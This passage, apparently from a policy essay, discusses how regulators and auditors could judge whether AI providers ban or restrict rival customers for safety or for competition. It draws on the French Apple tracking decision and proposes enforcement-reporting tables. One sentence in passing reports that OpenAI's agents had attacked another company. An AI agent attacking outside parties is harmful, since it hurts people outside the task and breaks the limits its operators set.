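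Larger samples can also be misleading. If 30 of 100 rivals use false accounts, compared with 5 of 100 other customers, and the provider bans everyone with a false account and nobody else, it will ban rivals six times as often without considering competition. A fair test would compare the ban rates of rivals and other customers separately among those who use false accounts and those who don't.

With the provider's permission, an auditor could run a more controlled test by sending identical requests from two accounts, one registered to a maker of programming tools and the other to a bank. Any consistent difference in blocks or fallbacks would then come from the customer's identity. The test would work well for automated filters but would reveal little about a one-time decision by executives about a single company, such as OpenAI's notice to Cursor.

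Brookings endorses a rule proposed by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, that would bar providers from discriminating unreasonably between similarly situated customers. The rule would give providers a reason to record why they treated two customers differently. Brookings thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. Courts would have to decide which customers count as similar, and a provider could always cite some difference in risk.

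### Timing

A restriction imposed just before a rival launches a product could fit either motive. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 ahead of the launch. A company trying to disrupt a competitor would choose that moment, but developers also test most heavily before a launch, so a provider that acted as soon as it noticed the tests would probably act then too. OpenAI had also been comparing the models' safety, which makes it harder to see how the cutoff protected anyone.

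Timing is even less informative about motive when the complaint is distillation. A developer has to collect the data before it can release the student model, so any prompt response is likely to come shortly before a rival's launch. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans.

It would help more to know when the provider found the danger. If it usually acts within a week of a finding, but waited five months in one case and then acted two days after the customer announced a competing product, the announcement better explains the timing. The delay could still be innocent, since investigators sometimes watch a network of accounts to learn its size before they close it. An auditor could check whether the provider also waits months in large investigations of fraudsters, who don't compete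 with it.

### Narrower measures and the Apple decision

If a provider rejects a measure that would have addressed the danger with less harm to its rivals, safety doesn't explain the extra harm. France's competition authority used this kind of reasoning in March 2025 against Apple, which had also defended a rule that burdened other companies as a protective measure.

The Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 25-D-02* (2025) concerns App Tracking Transparency, a prompt that iPhone apps must show before they track a user across other companies' apps and websites. Publishers use this tracking to sell targeted advertising, and Apple sells advertising in its own App Store. The authority accepted Apple's aim, writing that a dominant platform's efforts to protect its users' data are in principle legitimate. It also agreed with the CNIL, the French data protection authority, that the prompt gave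 users more control.

The authority then found that the prompt's design was neither necessary nor proportionate to that aim. The prompt didn't collect valid consent under data protection law, and Apple gave publishers no way to add the missing information, so they had to show users a second window. Users could refuse tracking once, but if they accepted it, they had to confirm their choice. According to the CNIL, a slight improvement to the prompt would have made the consent valid and kept the protection. The authority found that Apple had knowingly declined to make this change.

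The authority also compared these rules with Apple's rules for itself. Until it released iOS 15 in September 2021, Apple didn't ask for consent before using App Store data for advertising. After that it asked once, while publishers still needed consent twice. Apple argued that its prompt addressed a particular concern about tracking across companies. The authority answered that, by Apple's own estimates, only about 20 percent of users agreed to Apple's personalised advertising, fewer than agreed to tracking by others, which suggests that users didn't regard Apple's data collection as harmless.

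Companies that answered the authority's questions reported that, in 2022, 35 to 47 percent of users agreed to tracking through Apple's prompt, compared with 65 to 83 percent through the publishers' own windows. Small publishers with little data of their own were hurt most. The authority fined Apple €150 million for conduct that, according to its summary, *Targeted advertising*, lasted from April 2021 to July 2023.

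The authority did not find that privacy was a pretext, and the rule it applied didn't require it to. Under that rule, a dominant company's conditions are unfair if they are neither necessary nor proportionate, and the company has to supply evidence to justify them. Apple's engineers could have cared only about privacy and still designed a bad prompt. The decision calls the design a deliberate choice, but a company can make such a choice without wanting to hurt anyone. But a privacy motive alone doesn't explain why Apple refused a small change that would not have reduced privacy, so the refusal is some evidence of another motive, although stubbornness would also explain it.

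An AI regulator could ask the same questions about the Fable 5 limits. One is whether vetting customers would have addressed the danger with less harm to research. Another is whether the provider accepts similar limits on its own work or can show that its work is safer. The competition authority relied on the CNIL to judge whether a gentler design would still protect users. Similarly, a body such as AISI or CAISI could test whether a narrower filter would still stop the dangerous requests.

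The legal basis would be harder to establish for AI, because European law puts the duty that Apple broke only on dominant companies. Apple controlled the only store from which most iPhone users could get apps. Anthropic had about 40 percent of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, and many of its customers could switch to another model. The Apple case also took almost four and a half years from the first complaint, and an AI provider would replace its models and filters many times in that period.

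Narrower measures look easier in hindsight than they were. Anthropic now encrypts the reasoning in transcripts from several of its models so that only the account that created it, or a linked account, can read it. This makes it harder for a distiller to move the reasoning it has collected to a new account after a ban, and it burdens honest customers much less than a regional block would. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) credits the company's new methods with the recent fall in distillation. A regulator could reasonably ask why Anthropic still needed a broad ban after October 2026, but it couldn't blame Anthropic for not using these tools in 2025 if they didn't exist yet.

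A company can also harm rivals unnecessarily because it is rushing, which is how Anthropic explained initially hiding the Fable 5 limits. Rushing to launch is a commercial reason, but it isn't the same as wanting to hold rivals back.

### Whether the provider applies the rule to itself

Apple's single consent window was easy to compare with the publishers' two because all of them appeared on the same phone. A researcher could similarly compare a provider's own application with a customer's competing one, for example by sending the same hundred borderline security questions through Claude Code and Cursor, with the same Claude model selected in both. If the model answered 80 in Claude Code and 50 in Cursor, the danger of the questions couldn't explain the difference.

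The researcher would first have to rule out technical causes. A programming tool adds its own instructions and files to each request, and these can affect a classifier. Sending the same questions directly through the API would help show whether Cursor's additions were responsible. The provider may also know more about its own subscribers, such as their verified identities, and could reasonably give them more freedom. If safety is the motive, the provider should give the same freedom to Cursor users who verify themselves in the same way.

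The comparison is less useful for restrictions that depend on who does the work. Anthropic defends its own frontier research by saying that its safeguards are better than those of other developers, so unequal treatment would follow from its argument. An outside comparison of those safeguards, including at least one rival that Anthropic had restricted, would be more useful evidence. If the rival did as well as Anthropic and the restriction stayed in place, Anthropic would need a different reason for it.

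### Revenue given up

A company that loses money by enforcing a rule seems more likely to believe in it. Anthropic appeals to this intuition when it says its defences against distillation have cost it significant revenue and, according to The Tribune, blocked trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks.

Three trillion tokens may represent relatively little revenue. At an average price of $10 per million, they would bring in $30 million, about 2.4 percent of what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX for a single month of computing. The provider would lose even less profit, because it would no longer have to run its chips to produce those tokens. If it was short of computing power, it could sell the freed capacity to someone else and might lose almost nothing.

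Blocking a future rival can also be a good investment. A provider that cares only about profit should block a customer if

p × V > g,

where g is the profit it gives up now, V is the profit it would later lose to a stronger rival, and p is the chance that the block prevents that loss. If the block costs $20 million and a stronger rival would eventually cost $1 billion, it pays off as long as it has more than a 2 percent chance of working. A selfish provider and a careful one would both accept this sacrifice, so it barely changes the odds between them.

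A sacrifice is much better evidence of a safety motive when no commercial benefit is likely to follow. A provider that turned down a large contract from a surveillance company, for example, would lose the money without weakening a competitor. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of enforcement, mostly against people who are not Anthropic's rivals, in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. These cases count against the idea that Anthropic acts only when a competitor is involved. But most of these customers probably paid little, so Anthropic would have lost little revenue by acting against them.

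A provider can also give up revenue and help its rivals by holding back its own product. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that OpenAI delayed the launch of its newest model over safety concerns at the end of September. A purely competitive motive would not easily explain that delay. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution, since its agents had recently attacked another company and the US government was investigating it. Releasing a model is also a different decision from enforcing usage terms, and a company can be sincerely cautious about releases while still using its contracts to weaken a rival.

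### Internal documents

Records from the time of a decision can show what the people who made it said to one another before they had to defend it in public. The partners' comments were this kind of evidence in *Price Waterhouse*. For an AI provider, such records would include the security team's findings, messages between executives, forecasts of lost revenue and drafts of the announcement.

The order of a company's internal documents can be as informative as their contents. If a security report led to a meeting and the meeting led to a ban, the report probably mattered. If executives agreed on the ban first and then asked the security team for a justification, the safety reason looks like a pretext. Records of which alternatives the staff considered, and why they rejected them, would also help. For example, safety concerns would not easily explain a note rejecting a cheap and effective filter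 because the rival "would still be able to ship."

Such documents can mislead in both directions. A large company produces so many messages that a critic can nearly always find one from a salesperson delighted by a competitor's trouble. That message shows little unless the people who made the decision read it or thought the same way. But lawyers teach executives to avoid writing about competitors, so the absence of such messages may only reflect good training. And if a company's staff respect safety arguments, someone with a commercial aim may learn to present it as a safety concern, so that the internal documents give the same reasons as the press release.

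Public remarks can serve as a partial substitute, particularly when they make the company look less noble. Jared Kaplan's explanation that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI is credible for this reason. Brookings quotes a similar remark by Dario Amodei in an interview about programming. After noting that other companies also make models used for code, he said Anthropic was "not perfectly good" at keeping some of those companies from using its models internally. The remark suggests that Anthropic wants to keep competitors from using Claude and doesn't always succeed, but we can't tell from it whether he was worried about lost sales, unsafe models or both.

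### Who could obtain the evidence

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both consumer protection and competition law, has the strongest powers of any body now investigating the large providers. It confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it had opened an inquiry that summer into Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On October 14, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each over 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the commission is seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and plans to make top executives testify.

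The inquiry concerns harm to consumers, however, not the exclusion of rivals. Keith contrasts it with a 2024 FTC study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, which did examine competition. The new demands could still produce relevant evidence. The commission can act against practices that deceive customers, so it could compare what a provider told the public about a safeguard with what its staff wrote internally. The hidden Fable 5 limits would be an obvious subject, but Curi's account doesn't mention questions about them or about banned competitors.

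Court discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath, could reveal the motive for a particular ban. Musk's admission about Grok's training, for example, came out in sworn testimony. But the standard usage terms send most customers to private arbitration, where discovery is usually narrower and the results often stay confidential. Large customers also have a strong reason to settle. OpenAI and SpaceX ended their dispute over Cursor with a new agreement, so no judge examined OpenAI's reasons for the August notice.

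Lawsuits by people who never accepted the usage terms could produce more evidence. Curi reports that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14 for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That case could produce documents showing how OpenAI weighs safety against sales, but evidence that it underestimated danger to children wouldn't show why it acts against competitors. A provider that sued a distiller would face much closer scrutiny of its own records, because the distiller's lawyers could ask how the provider detected the copying and whether it had tolerated the same conduct by others.

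Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a provider with access to its staff and unreleased models, would be well placed to judge whether a danger was real. Amodei's September plan to pace the frontier included them. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that an outside evaluator can disagree with a provider in public. To judge motive, though, evaluators would also need account records and the minutes of enforcement decisions, which model testing doesn't require. A provider that invites evaluators can also limit what they see. Evaluators may also come under investigation themselves. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry includes METR.

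Audits under an Illinois law do not begin until 2028. If the auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, they could approve a provider that handles every danger properly but also bans harmless rivals. They would have to examine a sample of enforcement decisions to find those bans. They could review decisions from 2025 and 2026 only if providers had kept the records for at least two years.

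| Body | What it could see | Main gap | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | internal documents, sworn testimony | inquiry concerns consumers, not rivals | demands sent in October 2026 |
| Courts | internal documents, sworn testimony | arbitration and settlements | no ruling on OpenAI's notice to Cursor |
| Embedded evaluators | unreleased models, staff, safeguards | may not see account decisions | part of Amodei's September 2026 plan |
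| Illinois auditors | depends on the scope of the audit | may not cover enforcement against rivals | audits begin in 2028 |

### What providers could publish

Providers could answer many of these questions themselves, and they already publish some enforcement data. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. Anthropic enforces its usage policy, commercial terms and regional limits, among other rules, so a single total can't show how many of the banned customers were fraudsters, competitors or people in unsupported countries. Even 50,000 bans for distillation would have been only 3.4 percent of the total.

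A more useful publication would count decisions twice a year and let readers combine these categories:

| Category | What the provider would report |
|---|---|
| Customer | individual, small business, large partner or research group; whether it competed with the provider on the date of the decision |
| Rule broken | harm rule, no-compete clause, regional limit, or false identity |
| Danger alleged | cyberattack, biological weapon, copying without safeguards, another specific danger, or none |
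| Measure | fallback, blocked request, suspension, ban or ended contract |
| Timing | days from the finding to the decision, and days of notice |
| Outcome | upheld, reversed on appeal, or lifted under a new agreement |
| Exemptions | the rule waived, the type of customer and the main conditions |

The provider should also count the customers it reviewed and left alone, because without them nobody can calculate a rate. These invented figures show why the rates matter:

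| | Rivals reviewed | Rivals restricted | Others reviewed | Others restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific danger found | 40 | 36 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| No specific danger found | 60 | 36 (60%) | 600 | 60 (10%) |

Among customers not linked to a specific danger, this provider restricted rivals six times as often as others, even though 84 percent of the 452 customers it restricted overall were not rivals. That difference would not prove a competitive motive, since the provider might have vague but honest suspicions about rivals, but an investigator should examine it first.

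Company size matters in these tables, as the French case illustrates. Apple argued that the advertising industry had adapted to its prompt, but it relied mainly on figures for companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta and grouped smaller publishers as "Other". The authority was not persuaded, because small publishers were the most likely to suffer. A provider that reported only an average rate of wrongful bans could similarly hide a high rate among two-person companies.

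A dishonest provider could lower its restriction rate for harmless rivals by labelling some of them dangerous. If the provider in the example relabelled 30 of the 36 harmless rivals it had restricted, the rate would drop from 60 percent to 20 percent. An outside reviewer could catch this by taking a random sample of cases, removing the customers' names and anything else that showed whether they were rivals, and judging the danger again. If the reviewer found far less danger among rivals than the provider had, the provider's labels would be suspect.

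Providers would have legitimate objections to some of this. A distiller could learn from detailed figures which methods the provider catches, so the tables should give counts rather than detection signals, and providers could publish them after a six-month delay. Reporting one exemption for a large phone maker would effectively name the customer, so a provider could combine small groups in the public version and show the reviewer the full one. Smaller providers might struggle with the cost, although a company that bans few customers would have little to count.

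The reviewer would need a record of each decision, but not the customer's conversations. The provider could still delete those quickly, which can protect honest customers, because a one-page note would preserve most of the evidence about motive. The note would state what the provider found and when, which narrower measures it considered, whether the customer was a competitor, and who made the decision. The provider should write the note before acting and give the reviewer a copy, so that nobody could change the stated reasons later.
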